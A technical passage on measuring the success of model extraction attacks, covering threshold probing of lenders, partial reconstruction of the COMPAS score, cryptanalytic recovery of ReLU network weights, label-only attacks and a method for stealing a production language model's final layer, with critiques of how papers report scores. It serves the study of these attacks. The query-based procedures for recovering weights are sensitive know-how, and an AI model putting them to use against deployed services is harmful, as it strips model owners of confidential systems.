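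The published solution to this example gives weights proportional to (2, 1), but the paper's own equations lead to (2, −1). This is presumably a misprint, but it shows why the evaluator should score the direction of each weight separately. A surrogate with the published weights would have the right features and the right sizes, but a rise in the second feature would move it toward the opposite decision.

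Some services return *robust* counterfactuals, which lie a set margin beyond the boundary so that small changes do not undo them. An attacker who knows the margin can correct for it, but must also know which side of the boundary the original point was on. Finding this out takes one label query per counterfactual, which doubles the total number of queries.

These results assume that features can take any real value and that the service always returns the true nearest point. If a form accepts only whole years or whole units of currency, the returned point is rounded, and the recovered weights will usually be approximate. The line searches of Lowd and Meek, which use only labels, can also get as close to the weights as the attacker likes but can't recover them exactly.

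The evaluator can convert an error in the weights into a threshold error, which an applicant would understand. With $x_2$ held fixed, the rule $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$ has a threshold on $x_1$ of $(3 + x_2)/2$. A surrogate with weights 2 and −0.9 has the same threshold when $x_2$ is 0, but when $x_2$ is 10 its threshold is 6 instead of 6.5. Because the error varies with the other features, it is best to report it for several typical applicants.

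### When the true rules stay secret

Outside the laboratory, an evaluator often has a surrogate and access to the service but no copy of the true rules. The evaluator can still test each of the surrogate's thresholds directly. If the surrogate refuses incomes below 30,000, the evaluator takes an application that passes all the surrogate's other rules and submits it to the lender twice, with incomes of 29,999 and 30,000. A refusal followed by an approval confirms that the lender's decision changes at exactly that point for that application. For a feature that is not limited to whole numbers, the evaluator should also query the threshold value itself to check whether the inequality is strict.

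If the attacker found the threshold by binary search, the search already includes a query just below it and one just above it, and repeating them adds no information. The evaluator should use new applications that differ in their other features, because the threshold may depend on them. For example, a lender could require an income of 30,000 from employees and 35,000 from the self-employed.

A random sample of applications gives the result a margin of error. If 60 randomly chosen applications all show the change between 29,999 and 30,000, with 95% confidence at most about 5% of similar applications have their threshold elsewhere. Testing three claimed thresholds this way would take 360 queries, two per application for each threshold.

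The same test exposes invented rules. The surrogate in the earlier table refuses anyone who has been at their address for less than six months, but the lender will give the same answer at five months and at six. The test also exposes misplaced thresholds. The lender approves applications at both 30,499 and 30,500, so the true threshold must be lower, and a binary search below 30,499 will find it.

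The test cannot find rules that the surrogate lacks, because it only covers places where the surrogate has a threshold. To find missing rules, the evaluator needs applications that the surrogate would approve, drawn from as many different groups as possible. If the lender refuses one, the surrogate either lacks a rule or has one in the wrong place. The report should therefore give the number of claimed thresholds that passed, the step size, the number of applications used in each test, and a separate estimate of agreement on held-out inputs.

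For a linear target, old answers can also replace some new queries. Otto and colleagues show how to use any set of labelled inputs to find every other input whose label is already certain. For example, if a lender that considers only income has refused an income of 28,000 and approved one of 31,000, it must refuse everything below 28,000 and approve everything above 31,000, and the threshold lies between the two. This conclusion would be wrong for a lender that also has an upper income limit, because its rule is not linear.

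### A confidential risk score

Some auditors cannot query the model. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS score, which US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, keeps the formula secret, and the researchers had only a fixed set of scores and records from Broward County, Florida.

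Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and several subscales built from questionnaire answers. The subscales for the general score use 26 questionnaire items, and Rudin and colleagues had data for four of those items. Fitting a model to the available features would have been misleading because, if age is correlated with the missing answers, the estimated effect of age would include the effect of those answers. Rudin and colleagues criticize earlier attempts for this.

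They looked instead at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that the score is a sum of separate terms and that no term except those for the two ages can lower it. They also assumed that for most ages the data include someone with no earlier arrests and the lowest possible value on every subscale. Under these assumptions, the lowest scores show the effect of age alone. According to the documentation, these scores should form a straight line, but they formed a curve.

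Rudin and colleagues conjectured from about 100 people near this lower edge that the general score falls by 0.056 per year up to age 33.26, by 0.032 per year from then to age 50.02, and by 0.021 per year after that. They say nobody outside the company can verify these hypotheses.

The evidence against a straight line is stronger than the evidence for these particular breakpoints. If the assumptions hold, a clear bend in the lower edge is enough to reject the documented rule. Locating the bends is much harder because the lines on either side have similar slopes. The published coefficients, rounded to three decimal places, give lines that cross at about 32.7 and 52.5, compared with the reported breakpoints of 33.26 and 50.02. Rounding alone can move one breakpoint by more than two years, so the second decimal place in the reported values is a product of the fitting procedure and doesn't show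 how accurately the breakpoints were recovered.

The assumption about the lowest-scoring people also remains partly untested. Rudin and colleagues could check it for the criminal involvement subscale, for which they had every item, but they had no items for the work and education or substance abuse subscales. If people of certain ages never had the lowest values on those two, the lower edge could bend even with a linear formula.

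An auditor able to submit questionnaires could have determined whether the score is linear in age or follows the conjectured formula with three queries that differ only in age, set to 20, 40 and 60. If the score is linear in age, the score at 40 must be exactly halfway between the other two. Under the conjectured formula, it would be about 0.19 below that midpoint.

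## How to measure recovery of neural network parameters

Two neural networks can compute exactly the same function without sharing a single weight. Take these two networks, each with one input feature $x$ and one hidden neuron:

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-6)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x-20)$$

The ReLU units $2\max(0, 3x-6)$ and $0.6\max(0, 10x-20)$ compute the same function. Both return zero up to $x=2$ and then rise with a slope of 6, because $2\times3$ and $0.6\times10$ are both 6. An evaluator who compared the parameters one by one would find 3 against 10, −6 against −20 and 2 against 0.6, and would wrongly conclude that the extraction had failed completely.

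### Differences that no query reveals

These two networks differ only in scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the output unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues describe two other changes that preserve the output. One is reordering the neurons in a layer, and 16 neurons have about 21 trillion possible orders. The other is adding *dead* neurons, which never switch on. For example, if $x$ always lies between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$ is always zero.

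Neurons that are on for every tested input also can't be recovered uniquely from the network's outputs. For example, if every input satisfies $x \ge -1$, then $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ and the single neuron $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1.6)$ both equal $5x+8$. A weight between neurons in neighbouring layers has no effect if the two neurons are never on together. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) calls such weights non-effective.

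The scaling factor has to be positive. The neuron $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6-3x)$ also bends at $x=2$, but it is active to the left of the bend instead of the right. Its slope goes from −6 to 0, while the original's goes from 0 to 6. The slope rises by 6 in both cases, so an attacker who measures only the bend can't tell the two neurons apart. Attacks therefore tend to first recover a neuron's *signature*, which is cryptographers' term for its weights up to an unknown sign, and then recover the sign.

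### Aligning two networks

An evaluator who has both sets of weights can remove the harmless differences before comparing anything:

1. Starting with the first hidden layer, divide each neuron's incoming weights and constant by the length of its weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by that length.
2. Pair each of the target's neurons with at most one of the surrogate's, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Try each surrogate neuron with its sign reversed too, so that a right signature with a wrong sign shows up as such.
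3. Reorder the surrogate's neurons to match, and repeat for the next layer.
4. List any dead neurons and non-effective weights left out of the comparison.

Dividing by a neuron's first weight instead of the vector's length also fixes the scale, but it magnifies errors when that weight is close to zero. If the service returns only labels, the last layer needs a further adjustment, because adding the same amount to every logit or multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the label.

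Here is a target with two neurons and a surrogate that is nearly right:

| | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| As written | $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-6)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x-2.001)+0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x-20)$ |
| Aligned | $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4.002)$ |

Before alignment, the largest difference between corresponding numbers is 16, from the constants −4 and −20. After alignment it is 0.002.

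The evaluator should report the largest parameter error rather than the average, because one bad weight can spoil a network. This error is only meaningful relative to the size of a typical weight. In a vector of 784 weights with Euclidean length one, a typical weight is about 0.036, so an error of 0.01 would be more than a quarter of that.

The report should also give the share of neurons recovered in each layer. A neuron counts as recovered if its sign is correct and its signature matches the true one within a tolerance set beforehand. Neurons with some weights missing should be counted separately.

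The last figure is the worst output error found, which is 0.01 in the example. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* has a definition that covers both the size of output errors and how often they occur. Two models are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\left[\,|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted output error and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed $\varepsilon$. To support $\delta=10^{-9}$ at 95% confidence, random testing needs about three billion inputs, all with errors of at most $\varepsilon$.

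Ito and colleagues use a similar name for a different quantity. They call two classifiers $\epsilon$-functionally equivalent if their labels differ on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs from a stated distribution, so $\epsilon=0.02$ means at least 98% agreement.

### Recovering one hidden layer directly

Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that calculates the weights instead of training a surrogate. It works on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and fewer hidden neurons than input features, and it needs the logits as 64-bit numbers.

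The attacker first looks for *critical points*, inputs at which one neuron's input is exactly zero, the boundary between on and off. Along a straight line through the input space, the network's output is made of straight segments that meet at a bend wherever a neuron switches. The attacker measures the output and its slope at both ends of an interval, calculates where the lines extended from the two ends would meet, and queries that point.

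In the example above, the target's output is flat at $x=0$, and at $x=3$ it is 6 with a slope of 6. Extending the output as a straight line from each point gives two lines that meet at $x=2$, with a predicted output of 0. The target returns 0 there, so the attacker has found a bend. If the attacker starts from $x=0$ and $x=10$ instead, the lines meet at about 2.91, also with a predicted output of 0, but the target returns about 5.45. The interval must therefore contain more than one bend, and the attacker splits it. When an interval contains only one bend, a few queries locate it to 20 bits or more, whereas a binary search needs one query per bit.

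The attacker next recovers the ratios between a neuron's weights. At a critical point, they take a small step forwards and backwards along one feature and measure how much the slope changes. The other neurons contribute equally on both sides and cancel out, so the change equals the size of the feature's weight times the neuron's outgoing weight. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −4 on two features and an outgoing weight of 2. The slope changes by 6 along the first feature and by 8 along the second, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. To find out whether their signs match, the attacker steps along both features at once. The slope then changes by 2. It would change by 14 if the signs matched, so they are opposite.

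The weights could still be (3, −4) or (−3, 4). To determine which sign is correct, the attacker finds an input at which all hidden neurons output zero, and a direction that affects only the neuron being tested. Stepping one way switches that neuron on and changes the output, while stepping the other way leaves the output unchanged. This takes three queries per neuron.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute the hidden neurons' outputs for any input. The logits are a linear function of those outputs, so the attacker can recover the last layer by solving a system of linear equations with data from earlier queries. The total number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

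On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, they disagreed on two images on average. The attacks took between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the targets labelled only 29% to 46% of images correctly, yet the copies agreed with them on 100% of images for the smaller networks and above 99% for the larger ones. Two models that make so many mistakes would be unlikely to agree this closely just because they had learned the same task. Surrogates trained on a target's answers had levelled off at about 93% agreement on the clothing pictures, even though those targets were much more accurate.

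### Average error and largest error

Jagielski and colleagues report an average error of 0.0000009 in the first layer's weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports a largest weight error of about 0.29 and a worst-case output error of about 34 for the same attack on a network with 128 hidden neurons and one output. A single weight off by 0.29 would raise the ordinary average over 100,000 weights to about 0.000003, which is above the reported average, so the two evaluations can't have scored the same copy in the same way. But an average of 0.000003 would still look like near-perfect recovery to anyone who saw only that figure.

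Jagielski and colleagues traced the errors to failed slope measurements. About one measurement in 10,000 fails and leaves one weight badly wrong. The attack then calculates the neuron's constant from that weight, so the constant is also wrong, and this affects even those inputs where the feature with the wrong weight is zero.

They repaired the damage by keeping the recovered weights fixed and training a correction to the constants together with the last layer. In the worst case they describe, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. That copy can't have been among the five behind the 99.98% average, because a single score of 80% would have limited the average to at most 96%. An evaluator should score a copy both before and after such a repair, because the training raises agreement without correcting the wrong first-layer weight.

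### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, a bend in the output can come from any layer. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* recovers the first layer, then repeats the process on the remaining layers. To identify the first layer's bends, it calculates weight ratios at every critical point. Points from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while points from deeper layers give ratios that don't match one another.

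In layers after the first, the attacker can no longer change one incoming value at a time, and at any critical point about half the neurons in the previous layer are off. Each point therefore reveals only some of a neuron's weights. Suppose one point gives the first three weights in the ratio 2:1:4, and another gives the third to fifth as 8:6:2. The third weight is in both sets, so the attacker halves the second set and obtains 2:1:4:3:1. If the sets share two or more weights, the attacker can also use the overlap to check whether both points belong to the same neuron.

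Errors grow with depth. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer becomes $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover, so the attack refines each layer before going on to the next. When a hidden layer is wider than the input, the attacker has to try every combination of neuron signs, which takes few extra queries but exponential computing time. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, and 128 neurons have about $3\times10^{38}$.

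| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest weight error | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $1.4\times10^{-9}$ | $3.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | $1.1\times10^{-12}$ | $6.9\times10^{-13}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | $7.0\times10^{-9}$ | $9.0\times10^{-8}$ |

The first column lists the number of inputs, the number of neurons in each hidden layer and the number of outputs. The deeper networks are far smaller than the shallow one, so the attack's largest parameter count comes from a network with only one hidden layer.

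### Comparing attacks fairly

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) combined the methods of two earlier attacks in one program and found that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons. Researchers had compared networks that differed in size, depth or training data (random data or standard benchmarks), and runs that used different random seeds to train or extract the target.

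Each of these can matter more than the choice of attack. The figures below are average times to recover the signatures in the second layer of networks with 784 inputs and one output:

| Hidden layers | Training data | Training seed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 64 neurons | Random | 1 | 135 |
| 2 of 64 neurons | MNIST | 1 | 4,650 |
| 2 of 64 neurons | MNIST | 2 | 496 |
| 2 of 16 neurons | MNIST | 2 | 19 |
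| 8 of 16 neurons | MNIST | 2 | 470 |

With the same architecture and training seed, the network trained on MNIST took 34 times as long as the one trained on random data. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to neurons that rarely switch on in networks trained on real tasks, because the critical points of such neurons are hard to find. They also write that all the tests in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* used networks trained on random data, although that paper reports training its 100,000-parameter network on MNIST.

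The attacker's random choices affect the success rate as well as the time. In a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, a run with one extraction seed recovered the second layer in 54 seconds with no errors. Runs with three other seeds took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong. The four runs recovered 70% of the layer's neurons on average, compared with 100% in the best run.

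Differences in software can also distort comparisons of running time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues developed a fast method for recovering signs, but their original program took 845 seconds on one layer of 50 neurons. Foerster and colleagues moved the method to the library that the signature program used, which cut the time to 20 seconds. Recovering the signatures took 207 seconds, so sign recovery took about a tenth as long when both programs used the same library. Timing the two original programs would have made sign recovery appear to be the slower step.

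An extracted network can have nearly all of its neurons right and still agree poorly with the original. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing the sign of one hard-to-recover neuron in the second layer reduced agreement to 94.5%. With five wrong signs, agreement was between 55% and 68%, although more than 99.5% of the 1,024 hidden neurons were correct. A wrong sign in an early layer also prevents an attacker from recovering the next layer.

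As their main result, Foerster and colleagues report extracting an MNIST network with two hidden layers in 98 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for the earlier methods. They timed each layer separately, assuming that the earlier layers were already correct. A real attacker would have to find and fix any errors in those layers. They also describe the network as 784-64-64-1 with 16,721 parameters, but a network of that shape has 54,465. Evaluators should give the layer sizes as well as the total, and say whether the attack ran from start to finish using the layers it had recovered itself.

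### When the service returns only labels

Without logits, the attacker can't measure slopes but can still observe the decision boundary, which consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a neuron switches. With three features, the points where a first-layer neuron switches form a plane, and each crease the neuron makes in the boundary lies along a line in that plane. Two different lines determine the plane and therefore the neuron's signature.

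Ito and colleagues trace the progress of these *hard-label* attacks. The first, presented in 2024, needed exponential time to recover signs. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. To find a neuron's sign, the method follows the decision boundary away from a crease in both directions and measures the distance to the point where a neuron in a later layer switches. The neuron under attack is probably on in the direction with the shorter distance. On trained networks, they tested this step with a program that could read the target's internal values, so the test didn't show that an outsider could do it. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions the claim that the method runs in polynomial time.

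Ito and colleagues' own method recovers signs without further queries. A neuron's weights help determine the direction of the boundary only on the side of a crease where the neuron is on. Over many creases, the angle between the neuron's signature and the boundary's direction therefore varies more on that side.

The test used an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each. With 50 creases per neuron, the newer method correctly found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, compared with 337 for the older method. Guessing would get about 255 right. Both methods received the signatures and all earlier layers without error, so these scores measure sign recovery alone.

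The complete attack ran on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. It recovered all neurons except dead and almost-dead ones, and the copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian. Ito and colleagues believe this is the first such attack to succeed on trained deep networks using only labels.

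Gaussian inputs look like noise, not digits or clothes, so agreement on them doesn't measure agreement on natural inputs. It should also be compared with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. The choice of inputs also affects which neurons seem almost dead, so the evaluator should say which inputs were used to judge this. A neuron that rarely switches on can still decide the output for some inputs, as a rare rule does in a rule list.

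Other recent papers each address a single step. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the directions of the boundary pieces and claims exact recovery of all signs in polynomial time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) gives faster ways to group creases that belong to the same neuron. It describes label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common design for image models, as an open problem.

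| Work | Hidden layers | Output needed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1, up to 100,000 parameters without repair | Logits | Agreement on test images; average weight error |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 1 to 3, up to 100,480 parameters | One raw output | Largest weight error; worst-case output error |
| Foerster and colleagues | 2 of 64 neurons in the main result | One raw output | Time and correct neurons per layer, given the earlier layers |
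| Ito and colleagues, signs only | 5 of 128 neurons | Labels, plus error-free earlier layers and signatures | Share of correct signs |
| Ito and colleagues, complete attack | 4 or 6 of 16 neurons | Labels | Neurons recovered; agreement on Gaussian inputs |

Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows the layer sizes and can submit any real numbers as inputs, and that the target computes with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary images, with 256 possible values per pixel, would not allow the tiny steps that these attacks take.

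### Two limits

No attack can recover every network efficiently, as the networks described earlier that return zero almost everywhere show. Jagielski and colleagues build them from three-neuron "tents":

$$T(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$$

This function rises from zero at $a$, peaks halfway to $b$ and returns to zero at $b$. The network uses one tent for each of $k$ features, scales each to a height of 1, adds them up, subtracts $k-1$ and applies a final ReLU. The result can be positive only if all $k$ features lie inside their tents. (The published formula divides each tent by $b-a$, which gives a height of one half. Dividing by half that width fixes the proof.)

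If each feature can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ small boxes, and the network is non-zero in only one of them. A query that returns zero rules out only one box, so in the worst case the attacker needs about $p^k$ queries. The network needs $3k$ neurons in its widest layer, so the number of queries grows exponentially with width. Doubling the width of the earlier nine-neuron example raises the number of queries from 16.7 million to about 280 trillion.

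The final ReLU defeats the attacker by hiding the tents' bends. The bends extend across the whole input space, but outside the one box the final ReLU receives a negative number or zero, so it outputs zero. A network with a single hidden layer has no later ReLU to hide its bends, so the direct attack can find them along almost any line.

The other limit is that testing two known networks for equivalence is NP-hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove this by showing that such a test could solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the total 17, the network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, with the four numbers as weights and a tent between 16.5 and 17.5 applied to the weighted sum. It returns zero unless the chosen numbers add up to 17, as 3 and 14 do. Testing whether it is equivalent to a network that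 always returns zero therefore determines whether the subset-sum problem has a solution. Since subset sum is NP-hard, testing equivalence is too.

This result concerns arbitrary pairs of networks. If alignment has shown that two networks have nearly equal weights, the evaluator can bound their difference easily. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. For one hidden layer and features between 0 and 1, the output error is therefore at most

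$$\sum_j\Big[\,|\hat v_j|\big(\|\hat w_j-w_j\|_1+|\hat b_j-b_j|\big)+|\hat v_j-v_j|\,M_j\Big]+|\hat c-c|$$

Here $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are neuron $j$'s incoming weights, constant and outgoing weight, $M_j$ is the largest value the target's neuron can output, and $c$ is the constant of the output layer. $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, and hats mark the surrogate's values. With 784 features, 128 hidden neurons, outgoing weights of at most 1 and parameter errors of at most $10^{-9}$, the bound is about 0.0001. The bound is a certificate for every input in the range, like the record of searched boxes for a tree, although random testing would usually find a much smaller error.

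### One layer of a production language model

Attackers can recover part of a language model, even though language models are much larger than any network in the table above. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack on the last layer, which multiplies the model's final hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ to produce a logit for each vocabulary entry.

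The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, so the logits can't vary freely. In a toy model with a hidden state $(a,b)$ and four words, the logits might be $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. For every prompt, the third logit is then the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. Singular value decomposition finds such relations in a large collection of responses. It reveals $h$, and also the matrix $W$ up to a linear transformation.

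The transformation remains unknown because the attacker never sees the hidden state. Doubling $a$ and halving the weights that multiply it gives the same logits, and so does any other invertible change of coordinates with a matching change to $W$. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the model's final normalisation step places the hidden states on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. In principle, fitting that ellipsoid leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined, which reduces the number of unknowns from $h^2$ to about $h^2/2$. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives an efficient algorithm only for recovering $W$ up to an invertible transformation.

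The evaluator scores the recovered matrix by finding the linear transformation that brings it closest to the true matrix and measuring the remaining error. On open models, whose true weights are public, the root-mean-square error was 100 to 500 times smaller than the error of 0.02 between the true weights and those of a randomly initialised model.

Choosing the best transformation improves any candidate's score, so the random baseline should also be scored after its best transformation. The improvement is small when the vocabulary is much larger than $h$. With 50,000 entries and $h=2{,}000$, the best transformation of a random matrix would account for about 4% ($2{,}000/50{,}000$) of the true matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

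The recovered layer can't be run on a prompt by itself, because the attacker still lacks all the layers that turn text into a hidden state. Its agreement with the target therefore can't be measured, so an evaluator should report the recovered layer's size and error and leave agreement blank.

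## Where one score has stood for different quantities

Tramèr and colleagues describe their copies of Amazon and BigML models in two ways. They write in a summary of results that each attack "extracts a 100% equivalent model", and in the text that the copies match the targets "on 100% of tested inputs". They define an equivalent model as one that agrees with its target on every input in "an input space of interest". Some of their copies meet this definition, but others are only known to match on the tested inputs.

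### What the 100% rested on

The strength of each claim depends on how the attack built the copy.

| Target | Queries | How the attack built the copy | What supports the 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regressions | 41 on average | Linear equations with one solution | Recovered weights |
| Digit classifier on Amazon | 650 | Equations in the class probabilities | Recovered weights, up to a shift that no query reveals |
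| Income classifier on Amazon | 1,485 | Search for bin edges, then linear equations | Recovered weights, with bin edges located to 0.001 |
| Three trees whose leaves all have distinct identifiers | 5,966 to 101,057 | Path-finding | A proof, if no interval is narrower than 0.001 |
| German credit tree | 1,150 | Path-finding | The researchers' report that they recovered the exact paths |
| Steak survey tree | 4,013 | Path-finding | Tested inputs only |
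| Small neural networks | 54,100 on average | Training on the target's probabilities | Tested inputs only |

The digit classifier is a softmax regression, which has one set of weights per class. From the probabilities of any two classes $i$ and $j$, an attacker can calculate

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i-w_j)\cdot x + (\beta_i-\beta_j)$$

With 64 features, 65 suitable queries determine every difference between the classes' weights. Queries can reveal only these differences, because adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes no probability. Copying this type of model's probabilities therefore amounts to recovering its weights. In local tests of the same attack, the average distance between the two models' probabilities was below $10^{-7}$. Amazon did not let users download their models, so the researchers could not compare the recovered weights with the true ones.

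The income classifier also contains thresholds. By default, Amazon divided each numeric feature into bins that held equal shares of the training data, and gave each bin its own weight. The attackers varied one feature across its range and recorded where the output changed. They could not find the edge between two neighbouring bins with the same weight, because no query could reveal it.

Tramèr and colleagues warn that, for the neural networks, training may not produce an exact copy of the target. The only evidence for the 100% score is therefore agreement on the tested inputs.

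Their claim about label-only attacks is also too broad for neural networks. They report copies that match their targets on over 99% "of the input space for a variety of model classes". The neural network copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test records but only 98.24% of uniform inputs, and only the uniform figure estimates a share of the input space.

### An exact copy and a trained surrogate in one column

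Later researchers put these results next to results of a different kind. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) presents an attack that uses explanations to train a surrogate. The attacker submits an input and receives its label with an explanation from LIME or SHAP, two common tools that rank features by their influence on a prediction. The attacker then changes the most important features, submits the new inputs and trains the surrogate on all the labels.

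Their comparison with older attacks on decision trees includes these rows:

| Data | Attack | Score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | Path-finding | 1 | 246 |
| Iris | IWAL | 1 | 361 |
| Iris | Autolycus | 1 | 10 |
| Adult (census records) | Path-finding | 1 | 18,323 |
| Adult | IWAL | 1 | 244,188 |
| Adult | Autolycus | 0.937 | 1,000 |

The Autolycus paper defines its score, $1-R_{\text{test}}$, as "the label agreement between the target model and the surrogate models". Path-finding aims to recover every split in the tree, while Autolycus aims for a surrogate that gives the same labels, but the table's Iris results make Autolycus look like a way to get the same result with fewer queries.

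Ten labels are too few to locate the splits precisely. A tree that separates three species needs at least two thresholds, so the attacker can use five queries on each. Halving the interval with each query narrows a 6 cm range to about 0.19 cm. The explanations do not give the exact thresholds either. Magara and colleagues point out that the interval edges LIME returns by default are quartiles of its background data, not thresholds of the target.

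The test set is also very small, with 22 or 23 records (15% of the 150 in Iris). If a surrogate matches the target on all 22, the 95% upper bound on its disagreement rate is still about 13%. Training more surrogates and testing them on the same records would not lower that bound.

It is unclear where the scores of 1 for the older attacks come from. Oksuz and colleagues took the query counts for path-finding from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who list no agreement score beside them. The 1 presumably stands for the exact reconstruction that path-finding is supposed to achieve.

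Importance-weighted active learning (IWAL) is an approximate method. For each candidate input, the attacker compares the best tree so far with the best alternative that labels the input differently, and queries the input if both fit the past answers about equally well. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report only the accuracy of the resulting trees: 89.4% on Iris, where the target had 86.8%, and 80.2% on Adult, where the target had 81.2%. If target and copy were tested on the same records, these differences in accuracy mean that they disagreed on at least 2.6% of Iris records and 1% of Adult records, so a score of 1 would be impossible.

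The Iris target in *AUTOLYCUS* was also a different tree, since its accuracy was 100% rather than 86.8%.

The scores on Adult differ, but the reason can't be determined from the scores alone. A surrogate that scores 0.937 disagrees with its target on about 460 of the 7,326 test records. Those records could lie near slightly misplaced thresholds, or the surrogate could lack over a hundred leaves that each decide 0.05% of records. The query counts can't be used to compare the attacks' efficiency either, because they correspond to different scores. That comparison would require knowing how well a path-finding copy scores after 1,000 queries, or how many queries Autolycus needs to score close to 1.

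The rows for logistic regression have a different problem. The baseline counts come from the attacks on Amazon and include the search for bin edges. Without binning, Tramèr and colleagues needed at most one query per unknown parameter:

| Logistic regression on | Autolycus | Equation solving, as listed in the comparison | Equation solving without binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 queries, score 1 | 644 | 15 |
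| Breast cancer | 100 queries, score 0.992 | Between 644 and 1,485 | 11 |
| Adult | 1,000 queries, score 0.998 | 1,485 | 109 |

The breast cancer data in *AUTOLYCUS* had 30 features instead of 10, which would raise the count from 11 to 31. Oksuz and colleagues had no baseline count for that dataset and assumed one between the counts for Iris and Adult. They then claimed that their attack needed 6.4 times fewer queries. In their 2026 review, they say that no such ratio can be established.

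Unlike equation solving, however, Autolycus does not need probabilities, only labels and explanations. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an attacker who receives only labels and explanations can often train a surrogate with high test agreement from few queries. The 2023 paper names "probabilistic reconstruction" as the attack's main limitation compared with exact methods, and warns that surrogates may lack some branches. That warning is in the discussion, so readers who look only at the table will miss it.

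### One word for two measures

Chandrasekaran and colleagues seem to use "accuracy" for two different quantities in the same paper. In their results for decision trees, it means the share of correct answers. Their own tree gets 81.2% right on Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. They also report an "accuracy" of up to 98.2% on Adult for copies of support vector machines, classifiers that can have curved boundaries. That would be an extraordinary share of correct answers for this task, so the word almost certainly means agreement with the target there.

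The difference matters for the steak survey, where the target tree was right 52.1% of the time and the IWAL copy 73.1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the copies' test error as comparable to the targets'. If both trees were tested on the same records, this copy disagreed with its target on at least 21% of them, which makes it a poor copy even though it may better predict how people like their steak.

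Magara and colleagues write that the attacker wants a surrogate that is "functionally equivalent" to the target, and they measure this by agreement on a held-out test set. Their main findings are that some attacks produce surrogates with higher agreement than others, so the findings still hold if readers replace "functionally equivalent" with "in close agreement on natural inputs".

### Comparing attacks on image classifiers

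Even when researchers use the same formula, their scores may not be comparable. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying the behaviour of machine learning models. The largest group, with 47 papers, is on image classifiers. They conclude that "only a small fraction of prior attacks can be compared with each other".

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker starts with. Some attackers have images from the same source as the target's training data, others have images of similar or unrelated subjects, and some have no real images and must generate their own. The target may return labels, scores or explanations, and the attacker may or may not know its architecture. These choices give 24 combinations, with an average of about two papers each, not counting differences in the number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues found that a quarter of the configurations appeared in only one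 or two papers each, and several appeared in none.

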